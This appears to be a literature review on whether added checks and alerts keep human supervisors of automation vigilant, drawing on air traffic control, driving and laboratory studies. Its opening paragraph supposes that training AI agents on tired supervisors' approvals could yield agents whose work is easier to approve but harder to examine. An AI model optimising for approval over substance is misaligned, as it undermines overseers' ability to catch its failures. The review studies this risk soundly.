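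Mitchell and colleagues add a reason to worry about unseen lapses in AI oversight in particular. Developers may use people's approvals as a signal when they train an agent further. If a tired supervisor approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and developers count that approval as a success, training could produce agents whose work is easier to approve and harder to examine. The researchers present this as a possible feedback loop that no one has measured.

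They also concede that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge workers' performance. The monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law too, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. For example, a reviewer who knows her manager tracks review times can leave each item open for two minutes while she reads her email.

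If the argument is right, people who do well on checks should catch more real failures than people who do badly. This doesn't seem to hold for Hart's chat-box questions, since the busier participants did worse on them but better on the mission. It may hold for other checks, but each needs its own evidence. Even if people who do well on a check do catch more failures, the check may measure attention without improving it.

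### Expecting a test

The fourth argument is that expecting a check can keep supervisors attentive. A controller who knows that a fake conflict might appear at any moment has a reason to keep looking, even in a shift when none does. In *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control*, Badea, de Rooij and colleagues (2025) propose adding fictional aircraft to the traffic to make controllers more vigilant. In an earlier version, *Gamification for Increased Vigilance and Skill Retention*, they compare the idea to airport luggage screening, where software projects fictional threats onto scans. Their main concern is boredom, so the fictional aircraft may also help by giving controllers something to do.

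The best support for the effect of expectation comes from *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016). People watched a stream of pictures, pressing a key for city scenes and holding back for the occasional mountain. Each person started with $18. In one version, each wrong press on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, people would lose all $18 if they pressed for the one mountain with a green border. The experimenters told them it would appear at a random time but always showed it after ten minutes.

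With small losses, accuracy fell over the ten minutes. With a single large loss, accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the three groups that did this version second. When the large-loss version came first, accuracy fell in one group but not in another. Esterman and colleagues concluded that the prospect of a large loss sustains accuracy most reliably once people have practised. Their explanation is that small losses leave less and less at stake as the task goes on, whereas a single large loss keeps the stakes constant until it comes.

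If this carries over to supervision, a controller who knows there is exactly one planted case per shift is likely to relax once she has dealt with it, so designers shouldn't let her know when the last test has passed. But people may behave differently over a career of eight-hour shifts than in ten minutes with $18 at stake, and missing a planted case may carry no penalty. If the argument is right, supervisors who expect tests will catch more real failures between tests, without raising many more false alarms, even after months on the job. The tests would be of little use if this effect disappeared once they became familiar.

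### Six ways to keep drivers engaged

Keeping supervisors engaged has much broader support than checks do. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) examines cars whose software steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Of the seven systems in its sample from around 2017, only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver. Most relied on signs such as steering movements or hands on the wheel.

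Tesla's system had the most warning stages. It began with a message telling the driver to hold the steering wheel. Two seconds later the border of the display started to pulse, and beeps followed at 15 and 25 seconds. After 30 seconds the car began to slow down and turned off automatic steering for the rest of the drive, and at 37 seconds it turned on its hazard lights. Cabrall and colleagues describe such warnings as reactive, because they come only after the driver appears to have disengaged. They wanted carmakers to add measures that prevent disengagement, and sorted possible measures into six areas.

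| Solution area | Example | Share of surveyed papers that addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid the supervisory role | Have the driver either drive or do nothing | Under about 5% |
| 2. Reduce the amount of supervision | Return control to the driver from time to time | About 50% |
| 3. Change how the role feels | Make the car seem less capable than it is | Under about 20% |
| 4. Shape behaviour by reward, training or selection | Award points for cooperative driving | About 50% |
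| 5. Support the driver's thinking | Show clearly what the automation is doing | About 70% or more |
| 6. Use the surrounding situation | Continuously display the gap to the car ahead | About 70% or more |

Checks could play a part in several of the six areas, although none of the areas consists of checks. A planted hazard that earns points, for instance, would belong in the fourth. A proposal by Donald Norman, which Cabrall and colleagues place in the third area, comes closest to the first argument for checks. He suggested that a car might demand more participation than it needs so that the driver stays attentive.

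The percentages show what researchers recommend and don't measure whether it works. They come from 34 papers that Cabrall and colleagues found by searching Google Scholar for ways of "keeping" attention or engagement in supervisory control. A search worded this way is more likely to find papers that take the supervisory role for granted, which may partly explain why so few recommended avoiding it. Three raters chose the area that best fitted each paper, and all three agreed on only six of the 34, which is low but better than chance.

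### How often, and when

Careful supporters accept that checks can come too often. The diversions that worked for Ariga and Lleras came twice in 50 minutes, while a controller questioned at the rate Kim and colleagues used would face 30 questions in that time. Manly and colleagues say only that interruption can help people keep track of their goals "at times". Cabrall and colleagues describe an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which control passed between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder and favoured one part of the task. The experimenters warned that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several things to do.

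Mitchell and colleagues likewise want developers to save approval prompts for decisions that need human judgement, and to group related actions so users can review them together. They recognise that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, and that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. They don't expect any single measure to be enough.

The four arguments also call for different schedules. Two diversions an hour might keep the controller's goal fresh, but they would reveal little about her attention during the other 58 minutes. Measuring it well takes many more checks, which take up more of her attention. Predictable checks also involve a trade-off. In a driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues, which Cabrall and colleagues also describe, drivers controlled the car better when the automation handed it back on a fixed schedule than when it handed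 it back because they had looked away too long. A fixed schedule lets people prepare to take over, but they can also learn from it when it is safe to stop watching for a test.

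## The case that added checks distract

Opponents of added checks think supervisors miss failures late in a shift because watching has tired them, so an extra task makes the problem worse. They also object that checks interrupt supervisors, sometimes during an emergency, and that over time supervisors may learn to answer them without thinking or start working for a good score on them.

### Watching as hard work

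According to resource theory, attention is a limited supply that runs down with continuous use. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 1973 work. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) applies it to long periods of monitoring. An air traffic controller, for example, has to judge repeatedly whether what she sees is normal, and each judgement uses some of the supply. Answering a question uses more of the supply, which recovers with rest.

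Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested this theory against the view that people on a long watch stop making an effort. They had 64 students act as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. The students saw 20 pictures of parts a minute, each for a fifth of a second. A good part had two small dots at equal distances from a large one. One part in 20 was damaged, with one small dot half a centimetre too far out.

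Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part and did not press it for damaged ones. Robertson and colleagues had introduced this arrangement to make responding routine. If routine makes people put in less effort, the second group should have found the work less demanding and less stressful.

But both groups rated their workload almost identically, near the top of the scale. Other students, who sorted playing cards for four minutes, gave much lower ratings, so the scale could register an easy task. Both groups of inspectors also reported similar distress and became more worried about their performance, which people monitoring mindlessly presumably wouldn't.

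Detection declined less in the group that pressed a key for good parts, but this may not mean that keeping supervisors busy helps. Failing to press counted as rejecting a part, so students in that group who missed some key presses would have scored extra hits as well as false alarms. The group wrongly rejected 15.8% of good parts, compared with 3.0% in the other group.

The experiment supports the claim that people keep trying more strongly than the claim that stimulation wouldn't help them. Resisting boredom may itself be hard work. Both groups also scored low on engagement, a measure that combines energy, motivation and concentration, as underload theories would predict.

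Measurements of blood flow don't depend on people's own ratings. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes experiments that used ultrasound to track how fast blood moved through arteries in the brain. During watches of 30 to 40 minutes, blood flow slowed as detection declined. Blood flow stayed steady in people who looked at the same display with no task, so sitting in front of a screen did not by itself explain the slowing.

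In one of these experiments, people watched a simulated air traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. For some of them, a voice said "LOOK" up to about ten seconds before a collision course appeared. Detection did not decline when this cue was always right, but it did when the cue was right 80% or 40% of the time, or when there was no cue. Blood flow in the brain followed the same order, but only on the right side and only when the aircraft were faint. The researchers' explanation is that people can save their effort until they hear a perfectly reliable cue. A chime at arbitrary times does not let a controller do this, because a conflict could still appear between chimes.

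The blood-flow evidence has a gap. In a 12-minute task, detection declined but blood flow did not. Warm and colleagues suggest the task may have been too short for a change in blood flow to appear, but something else could have caused the decline in detection.

Resource theory also has a close rival in resource control theory, which Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. It holds that people's capacity for attention stays constant but shifts towards unrelated thoughts. In their experiment, people judged sets of three-digit readings. Lapses were more common in the last four minutes than in the first four, but the effect on people's responses was small. If reading instruments tires people this little, a check has less scope to either deplete their attention or restore it.

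If resource theory is right, supervisors who get demanding checks should miss more failures than those who don't, and the gap should widen over the shift. Spending the same amount of time resting should also help more than any check. *Mental effort causes vigilance decrease due to resource depletion* supports the theory, because adding stimuli to relieve the monotony made no difference and performance declined most in the more demanding version of the task.

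### What an interruption costs

Even a supervisor who isn't tired can lose her place. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) offers a model of how this happens. It treats goals as ordinary memories that fade, whereas earlier researchers had often assumed that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a special store, ready for use. In the model, each goal has a level of activation, and the most active one directs what a person does.

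Suppose the controller notices two aircraft that may come too close to each other and plans to check them again in a minute. Then a question appears beside the radar. To answer it, she has to make the goal of answering more active than her existing goals, which takes time. Meanwhile, her intention to check the two aircraft fades.

When she finishes the question, its goal is still active, as are other recent goals. Altmann and Trafton define the interference level as the expected activation of the strongest competing goal. If the activation of her intention has fallen below that level, she is more likely to think of something else. The harder she had to concentrate on the question, the more its goal is likely to interfere afterwards.

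A cue can bring the intention back. Seeing the two aircraft might remind her of what she meant to do, but only if she linked them to that intention before turning away and can see them when she returns. The time she takes to recall the intention is part of the resumption lag.

Experiments support the main parts of this account. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis studied interruptions of up to a minute in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, and found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding ones. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, interrupted people who were solving puzzles. People resumed more easily if they had a moment before the interruption to take in visual cues, but had more trouble if those cues changed afterwards.

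The cues on a radar screen change even when the controller does nothing. Kim and colleagues left each question open for 30 seconds. In that time, an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 4 nautical miles, most of the 5 nautical miles that controllers must keep between aircraft.

Sometimes people never resume an interrupted task. Adams and Pew (1990), in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, discuss an airliner that crashed at Detroit in 1987 after taking off without its flaps lowered. The crew had begun the pre-flight checklist properly, but air traffic control interrupted them before they verified the flaps. They then dealt with a change of runway, confusion about which taxiway to use and late weather information. When the aircraft struggled to climb, they blamed wind shear, which they had been warned about.

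The crash shows how much damage an interruption can do, but it is weak evidence against checks. The call from air traffic control was part of the crew's real work, and the task it interrupted was itself a safeguard against forgetting.

If interruption is the main problem, supervisors should be worst at catching failures in the seconds after a check, especially a long or difficult one. Fatigue would impair them more generally, so researchers could tell the two apart by varying how soon after a check a failure begins. Interruption should do less harm if a short warning comes before each check, and little harm if the supervisor has no unfinished task. A question about the two aircraft that worry the controller might even remind her of them.

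### Competing for the same eyes

Some checks are likely to interfere with monitoring more than others. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several supplies of attention, so two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. Watching radar uses the controller's eyes and her memory for positions. Answering a written question about which aircraft will leave the sector next uses both too. She can answer a spoken question aloud from general knowledge without using either, but that question gives her no reason to study the traffic. So the questions most likely to update her knowledge of the traffic are also the most likely to distract her from watching it.

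Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested whether this kind of overlap matters. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students watched ovals flash up 50 times a minute and pressed a key when one appeared slightly farther from the centre than usual. After about three and a half minutes, they spent 106 seconds resting, doing another task or carrying on. The table shows how their performance changed from just before this period to just after. Sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell the two positions apart, was about 0.86 beforehand, where 1 is perfect.

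| Activity during the break | Overlap with watching the ovals | Change in sensitivity | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, with a countdown | None | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remember letters | Little | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Watch for a rare letter | Both involve watching for signals | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Remember the positions of dots | Both involve spatial memory | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
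| Carry on watching the ovals | Complete | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Helton and Russell had predicted that rest would rank first, letter memory second and carrying on last, with the other two tasks third and fourth in either order. Only two of the 120 possible orders fit that prediction, and each measure produced one of them. However, several of the differences were small, and Helton and Russell acknowledge that the tasks may also have differed in overall difficulty.

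Every group that switched to another task did better afterwards than the group that carried on, which supporters of checks can cite as evidence. But no ovals appeared during the breaks, so nobody could miss one. A controller could miss something while answering a question, because her traffic keeps moving. The benefit of switching was also inconsistent: in the first experiment, with 266 students, sensitivity fell by almost the same amount whether people switched to watching for letters or carried on with the ovals.

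A check still interferes with monitoring even when it uses a different supply of attention. Helton and Russell report that, in their earlier studies, people's detection declined more when they had to remember something during the watch, whether verbal or spatial. Spatial memory tasks caused additional interference. Reading questions aloud to the controller would probably reduce the interference but not remove it.

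### Answering without attention

Checks may also lose their effect through repetition. A controller who must press a key every five minutes does so 96 times in an eight-hour shift, or more than 19,000 times in 200 shifts. The signal might at first remind her to look at the traffic, but later it may only prompt her to press the key. Adams and Pew describe a similar progression in general terms, from the slow, conscious thought that a new situation demands to the almost automatic response that a very familiar one can produce.

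The experiments used to argue for checks give some support to this worry. Robertson and colleagues' subjects apparently stopped thinking about a key press they repeated. Manly and colleagues' stroke patients learned to link a tone with their goal, but it is uncertain whether that link would survive thousands of tones.

Repetition alone may not make a response automatic, though. Half the students in Grier and colleagues' experiment had to press a key about 950 times in 50 minutes, and they still found the work demanding. They had to inspect each part before deciding whether to press, whereas a controller who gives the same response whatever is on her screen doesn't need to inspect anything.

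The objection that controllers answer checks automatically is hard to reconcile with the claim that checks use up attention, because a key press made without thinking probably takes little attention from the traffic. Opponents can more plausibly argue that designers must choose between checks that supervisors answer automatically, which reveal little about their attention, and checks that require thought, which distract from the work. Supporters could reply that a brief, varied check might require enough thought to be useful without distracting supervisors much.

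Researchers could test for this kind of habit by following supervisors for several weeks and occasionally asking them an unexpected question about the traffic just after they respond to a check. If responding has become automatic, they will still answer checks promptly but know no more about the traffic than supervisors who have no checks. Changing the form of the check should make it useful again, at least for a while.

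### Working for the score

Managers can count answers to checks every day, but they rarely see how supervisors handle real failures. At the rate Kim and colleagues used, a controller would answer 36 questions an hour. If she spent 1,500 hours a year at her screen and the software failed four times, she would face 54,000 questions, or 13,500 for every failure. Her record would therefore consist almost entirely of her answers, even if everyone agreed that the failures mattered far more.

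She could come to treat the questions as her main job without deciding to neglect the traffic. In Altmann and Trafton's model, the most active goal directs behaviour. She often practises the goal of answering questions, while trying to catch failures almost never produces a result she can see. This extends their model, which they tested on a puzzle and not on employees.

Adams and Pew make a related distinction between using a cockpit computer to fly and attending to the computer itself. A pilot who reprogrammes a descent is managing the flight, but if he has to work out why the computer won't accept his instruction, they consider the computer a diversion. By that standard, a prompt to press a key to prove one is awake is always a diversion, while a question about traffic is harder to classify.

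Hart's busier participants seem to have put the mission ahead of her chat questions, but they were competing for a prize based on overall performance, not on the quality of their answers.

An experiment could give two groups the same checks and tell only one that managers will see the results. If the score becomes the goal, that group will do better on the checks but catch fewer real failures than the other group. If it catches more real failures, telling people that managers will see their results will have motivated them to pay attention to their whole job.

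### Checks during an emergency

A check on a fixed schedule can arrive during a failure. On Kim and colleagues' schedule, a failure at a random moment has a 30% chance of starting while a question is open. A controller with four minutes to resolve a conflict would face two or three questions in that time.

Adams and Pew explain why added checks would be especially distracting when a pilot is busy. A pilot with several urgent tasks has to keep track of them and decide which to do next. When two are almost equally urgent, he may have to look for a compromise. Choosing therefore takes the most effort when he has the least time for it. Even ignoring a check takes some attention, because he must first recognise what it is and that it can wait.

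If this argument is right, checks could slow people down when they are busiest yet seem harmless when averaged over a shift. An experiment with failures only in quiet periods would miss the slowdown. Postponing checks when work is heavy should reduce the harm. Adams and Pew suggest that people's attention is easiest to capture just after they finish a task, so that would be a better time for a check.

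Designers can have the software postpone checks when it detects a failure, but the supervisor is there mainly to catch the failures it misses. During one of those, the software might still detect that the controller is busy if she is giving many instructions or talking to several pilots. But if she has said and done nothing because she is working out what is wrong, it could classify her as inactive and send her a question.

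### When a supervisor has attention to spare

Participants in the experiments that support resource theory worked much harder than many supervisors do. The students in Helton and Russell's experiments had to judge an oval every 1.2 seconds, whereas Hart's participants had almost no required tasks. A supervisor with so little to do may have plenty of attention left for a check, especially if she was only daydreaming. Gyles and colleagues also list microsleeps as a possible cause of lapses, and a loud chime that wakes a drowsy controller doesn't interrupt any useful work.

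Resource theorists support some kinds of help. Grier and colleagues recommend clearer signals, sound instead of visual displays where possible, feedback on performance and reliable warnings of trouble. Warm and colleagues also suggest a monitoring check that would use blood-flow measurements to show when a supervisor could need assistance or a rest, without requiring her to do anything.

The right way to help a supervisor whose performance is declining depends on the cause. A controller who reacts slowly may be bored, drowsy or exhausted from watching closely. A brief task might help if she is bored, but she needs a break if she is exhausted, and the delay looks the same in both cases.

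## Whether an alert or added task restores vigilance

Underload theories predict that an air traffic controller who has been watching her screen for half an hour will catch more aircraft conflicts after she hears a tone or a recorded voice asks her to put some digits in order. Resource theory predicts that the digit task will make her catch fewer. Several teams have tested these predictions in the laboratory, but their results are inconsistent, partly because they added the stimulation at different times and partly because most tested very few people.

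### An alarm after every missed target

Mark St. John and Matthew Risser suspected that both theories were partly right. They thought a second task could rouse a tired watcher and even help her attention recover, as long as she didn't need her eyes for it. They published their first test of this idea in 2007. *A real-time closed-loop system for predicting and counteracting lapses of attention* (Kobus, St. John and Risser, 2008) summarises that test for the US Army, which funded the work.

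People watched a screen where a truck icon appeared every two seconds in one of six fixed places, for less than half a second. About three times a minute, a truck was slightly larger than the others, and they had to report it. Each person did two 45-minute sessions, one without help and one with an intervention after every larger truck they missed. For some people, the intervention was an alarm like a ring tone. Others heard three or four digits and had to rearrange them in their heads.

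The alarm and the digit tasks each reduced misses by about 30%. St. John and Risser had expected the digit tasks to work better because they are more engaging. People did find the alarm more frustrating and less appropriate. But they were worse at detecting targets that appeared while they were rearranging digits. The experiment therefore found both the benefit that supporters of checks predict and the interference that opponents predict, and the benefit was larger over 45 minutes.

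However, an alarm that follows every miss also tells people that they missed something. Feedback was one of the few things that helped Mackworth's subjects in the clock test, so St. John and Risser may have measured the effect of feedback as much as that of stimulation. A controller would never have an alarm like this, because software that could detect that she had missed a conflict could also detect the conflict, and should alert her to it directly.

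People whose detection declined most without help gained most from the interventions. That fits the idea that checks help those who need them, but some of the gain would happen anyway, because someone who has an unusually bad session tends to do better in another one. Kobus and colleagues also give no figures for false alarms, so people may have missed fewer targets partly because they became more willing to report trucks whose size they were unsure of.

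### Catching the lapse before the miss

St. John and Risser wanted a system that detects inattention from physical signs and steps in before the watcher misses anything, but they used misses as a stand-in for those signs. Earlier in the project, they had combined four measures: how wide people's eyes were open, how much their heads nodded, and two indices of alertness from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity in the brain. Together, these measures accounted for 42% of the variation in how often people missed targets, though no single measure accounted for more than 13%.

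When Kobus and colleagues fitted the same measures to each person separately, the measures accounted for between 32% and 91% of the variation. Those figures probably overstate how well the method works, because each session had only ten five-minute blocks. Four measures unrelated to attention would, on average, account for about 44% of the variation in ten numbers by chance.

St. John and Risser tested the complete system in a 2009 study. Eighteen people kept watch for 40 minutes and received a demanding second task either when the system detected inattention or at random times. Misses increased during the session in both conditions, but people missed 17% fewer targets overall when signs of inattention triggered the task.

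This is the best evidence that timing matters, because the added task was the same in both conditions. But the study had no condition without the task, so it can't show that the task helped. For example, people might have missed 20 targets without the task. If the randomly timed task distracted them into missing 24, and the triggered task had no effect, the triggered condition would still show 17% fewer misses.

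Even a good detector of inattention would often go off at the wrong time. If a controller isn't paying attention to the traffic for one minute in ten, an eight-hour shift contains 48 inattentive minutes and 432 attentive ones. A detector that flags 80% of the inattentive minutes and wrongly flags 10% of the attentive ones would prompt her about 80 times, and more than half of those prompts would interrupt her while she was paying attention.

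### Two attempts that found no benefit

Scheduling interventions at random would be much cheaper than using sensors, if it worked. French, Carretta and Flach (2011), in *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, tested a partly random schedule on 16 civilian and military employees of a US Air Force base. Participants watched simulated video from two fixed cameras at city road junctions and looked for suspicious behaviour among ordinary street life. Each did one 45-minute session without interventions and another with either alarms or a mental task.

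Hits fell from the first 15 minutes to the second, then partly recovered. Neither intervention significantly changed hits or false alarms, and people found the work about equally demanding with and without them. The experiment differed from the truck experiment in almost every way.

| | Truck experiment (2007) | French and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people looked for | A slightly larger truck icon | 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour |
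| Where it appeared | One of six fixed places | Anywhere in two video scenes |
| How long it was visible | 0.4 seconds | 11 seconds (median) |
| Targets in 45 minutes | About 135 | About 18 |
| When the intervention came | After each missed target | At partly random times |
| Effect on detection | About 30% fewer misses | No significant difference |

French and colleagues suggest that the schedule may explain the different results, but they acknowledge that the tasks might instead. They changed both at once, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Interference is a less likely explanation because a person can finish a short mental task and still have time to notice something that stays in view for 11 seconds.

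Having so few targets in the video experiment also made any benefit hard to detect. If people missed a quarter of the targets, they would miss about 34 in the truck experiment and four or five in the video experiment. Reducing misses by 30% would mean catching about ten more targets in the truck experiment, but only one or two more in the video experiment. Only about eight people received each kind of intervention, so a gain of one target per person would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between people.

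One result counts mildly against the underload theories. Participants rated the workload of watching the video at about 34 out of 100, compared with 62.5 for a 12-minute letter-detection task they had done beforehand. If those theories were right, people with that much attention to spare should have benefited from extra stimulation.

Carretta and French (2012), in *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, came closer to isolating the trigger. They gave people a mental task on a schedule like the one in the 2009 study, but regardless of anyone's actual state, and added a condition with no intervention. Performance declined over the session, and the mental task made no difference.

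A pattern of interruptions like the earlier one was therefore not enough by itself. Either the task has to come when that particular person's attention has lapsed, or it doesn't work on this kind of watch. Carretta and French concluded that the benefit might not carry over to real work, especially if nothing links the task to signs of inattention.

### Chimes for people who were already watching

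Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested alerts on a task closer to supervisory control, using the same simulation as Hart. Nine MIT students each did two four-hour sessions on different days, one with chimes and one without. The researchers programmed the chimes in advance to become more frequent and then less frequent in a cycle, to prompt the kind of regular switching shown by the runner-up in Hart's study.

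The chimes did not significantly change people's scores, how busy they were, or how they divided their attention. The average score was lower with the chimes, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so it is not evidence that the chimes did harm.

The chimes had little distraction to correct, because participants were distracted for only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in Hart's experiment. Participants also scored lower than the general population on a questionnaire about how easily people get bored. Some said the chimes confused them, because they were already using the interface and couldn't see why it was alerting them.

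Mkrtchyan and colleagues saw a possible benefit for the most distracted participant, who was distracted for 31% of his session with chimes. He was the only participant whose attention to the screen significantly rose and fell with the number of chimes. He also scored above average in that session and below average in his other session, which the researchers took as a sign that alerts can help people like him.

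But his score was lower with the chimes than without them. He moved above the average only because the average was even lower, and that difference was not significant. The session with chimes was also his first, so practice may have helped him in the session without them. The link between his attention and the chimes is also weak evidence, because if researchers test nine people separately at the usual threshold, at least one will show a connection by chance about 37% of the time.

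An experiment of this size can reliably detect only very large effects. When nine people each do both sessions, the average change in score has to be about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes to give an 80% chance of a significant result. The chimes could therefore have been moderately useful or harmful without Mkrtchyan and colleagues detecting it.

### Questions during an automated drive

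The clearest benefit of added tasks appeared in a larger experiment on driving. Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but Demanding*, showed 117 licensed drivers a 45-minute video of a trip in a partly automated car. A vehicle came the other way about every two seconds. Of the 1,350 vehicles, 68 crossed the centre line, and participants had five seconds to press a key each time one did.

One group only watched. The other two also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions, spread unpredictably over the drive. One of these groups got general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other got questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour, so participants had to look for the answer.

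People who answered general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the 68 hazards, while the other two groups each detected 94.5%. The questions reduced the number of missed hazards from three or four to one or two. The gap appeared mainly in the second half of the drive, as the underload theories predict. Detection in the general-knowledge group fell early and then held steady, while it kept falling in the other groups until the third quarter.

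The questions didn't speed up responses. Across all three groups, response times rose from about 1.03 seconds in the first quarter of the drive to 1.11 in the last, with no significant difference between groups. People in the general-knowledge group were also somewhat more willing to press the key, which may account for part of their advantage. They didn't raise significantly more false alarms, but false alarms were so rare in every group that Mishler and Chen urge caution in interpreting this.

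Neither theory predicted the whole result. According to resource theory, both kinds of question should have made detection worse, but neither did. According to the underload theories, as Mishler and Chen read them, both kinds should have helped, and questions about the road should have helped most. Mishler and Chen suggest that both theories are partly right. Questions about the road may have roused drivers but also taken their eyes off the oncoming traffic, so the benefit and harm cancelled out.

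The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. Goal habituation could also explain them, since only the question about January gives drivers a break from the goal of watching the road. Under either explanation, designers may have to choose between keeping drivers vigilant and checking whether they are. The questions that best kept people vigilant would be useless as a check, because a driver can answer the question about January with her eyes shut.

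Mishler and Chen also made the conditions favourable by never asking a question while a hazard was on the screen. A real car couldn't time its questions to avoid hazards that its software had missed. All the hazards were of one kind, and the drivers responded by pressing a key instead of taking over the car.

Still, the result fits a pattern that Mishler and Chen found in earlier research. The added tasks that helped were mostly brief and occasional, and did not overlap with the monitoring. Drory found that people driving a simulated truck did better with a short voice task every 15 minutes. Pop and colleagues found that people monitoring air traffic avoided the usual decline when they had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace.

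The added tasks that did harm tended to be continuous, load people's memory and run at the same time as the monitoring. For example, a meta-analysis by Caird and colleagues linked phone use while driving to poorer hazard detection and more collisions. St. John and Risser's digit tasks also fit the pattern, since they helped overall but did harm when they coincided with a target.

Other driving studies fit resource theory better. Mishler and Chen describe two by Greenlee and colleagues, in which people in a simulated automated car watched for hazards. Detection declined over the drive and was worse when vehicles passed more often or hazards could appear in more places. More stimulation of this kind didn't help, because it made the watching harder.

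### Breaks and cues in a much larger sample

Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested both underload theories on 498 people. Some briefly switched to another task during a watch, which should restore a faded goal. Others received cues with no information about the targets, which should stop them from watching mindlessly. Comparison groups had neither.

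Every group got worse at distinguishing targets and slower to respond, by about the same amount. The groups also reported similar workloads and numbers of stray thoughts. With so many people, this is much stronger evidence of little or no effect than the null results from the small experiments. Helton and Russell supported it with a Bayesian analysis, in which the data fit the assumption of no effect substantially better than the assumption of some effect.

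Their result conflicts with *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, in which two switches in 50 minutes prevented the decline. The group that benefited had only about 21 people, so that result is more likely to be a fluke than one from a sample of hundreds.

The conflict with Mishler and Chen is harder to explain. Their questions made people listen, think and speak, which may interrupt mind-wandering better than a cue people can ignore. Another explanation may be that stimulation helps only in monitoring tasks that don't tire people much, although it made no measurable difference in French and colleagues' undemanding video task.

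Rest has more consistent support from the same laboratory. In the first experiment of their later study of rest, Helton and Russell found that sensitivity rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after rest and fell after the other two activities. Responses slowed after all three, but least after rest.

The researchers think that a break may not be restful if people don't know when it will end, because waiting for the task to resume also requires vigilance, so they kept telling resting participants how much time was left. A controller who might be called back at any moment may benefit less from a break than its length suggests.

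### Watching while doing something else

In many jobs, the extra stimulation comes from the work itself. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) studied this in two experiments with 123 people. In the first, students saw a series of letters for about 12 minutes and pressed a pedal for every letter except X. They then repeated the task while using a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target.

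During the combined session, students pressed for about 98% of the letters that required it, with no decline over time, but their responses became slower. The steady hit rate is weak evidence that they stayed attentive, since about four letters in five required a press and pressing could easily become automatic. The X was a better test of attention, and students correctly held back for it only about 71% of the time.

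Every student did the letter task alone first, so Rann and Almor warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences between the sessions. The steering could have caused the slowing, reduced it, or had no effect on it. The experiment does show that vigilance can decline within 12 minutes even when people have plenty to do.

Rann and Almor conclude that no single theory explains their results. They think overload, underload and opportunity cost all play a part. Opportunity cost here means that people move their effort to whatever seems most worthwhile at the time. If so, a supervisor with several tasks might neglect the automation because she judges, perhaps correctly, that another task needs her attention more, and a chime wouldn't change that judgement.

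### Who needs the alert, and when

These experiments suggest that the same alert or task can help or distract, depending on what triggers it and on the supervisor's state. A chime at a random moment would have reached a distracted person far more often in Hart's experiment than in Mkrtchyan and colleagues' version. It could therefore help one crew and annoy another, even though both were doing nearly the same job.

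The size of any benefit is much less certain. A convincing test of triggering would need three groups doing the same watch. The first would get a brief task whenever a sensor detected inattention. Each member of the second would get the task at the same moments as a partner in the first, whether or not they were attentive themselves. The third would get no task. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the trigger matters, and comparing each with the third would show whether either schedule is better than no task.

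Researchers need about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. That makes 192 people across three groups, more than ten times as many as in the 2009 study. Researchers would also have to make failures rare, because people who see a target every half-minute or so never go through the long uneventful periods when an alert might be most useful.

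## Whether questions about the situation build awareness or interrupt it

Supporters of checks expect a question about the traffic to help more than a chime, because the controller has to work out an answer. Mishler and Chen's experiment offers little support for this, since drivers who answered questions about the road detected no more hazards than drivers who only watched. But the drivers only had to press a key in response to a hazard, while a controller whose software fails may have to take charge of a dozen aircraft. Knowing where they are all going should matter more for that task.

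### Eight people take over a sector

Kim and colleagues designed their questions to prepare people for such a takeover. They couldn't get professional controllers, so they tested four staff members and four students from an aerospace engineering faculty, all of whom had taken part in similar experiments. Software ran a simplified sector in which every aircraft flew at the same altitude. Participants watched and clicked "yes" or "no" to each question, and a counter showed how many they had answered correctly.

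After either 7 or 29 minutes of watching, an alarm sounded, and both the software and the questions stopped. Participants then had to steer the aircraft by hand, with four conflicts still to come.

The questions came in two sets. The simpler set tested perception and comprehension, with questions such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type. The harder set tested comprehension and projection, with questions such as whether one aircraft needed to overtake another to stay clear of a third. Each participant received both sets and faced an early and a late failure with each. Kim and colleagues expected the harder questions to prepare people better, especially after a long watch.

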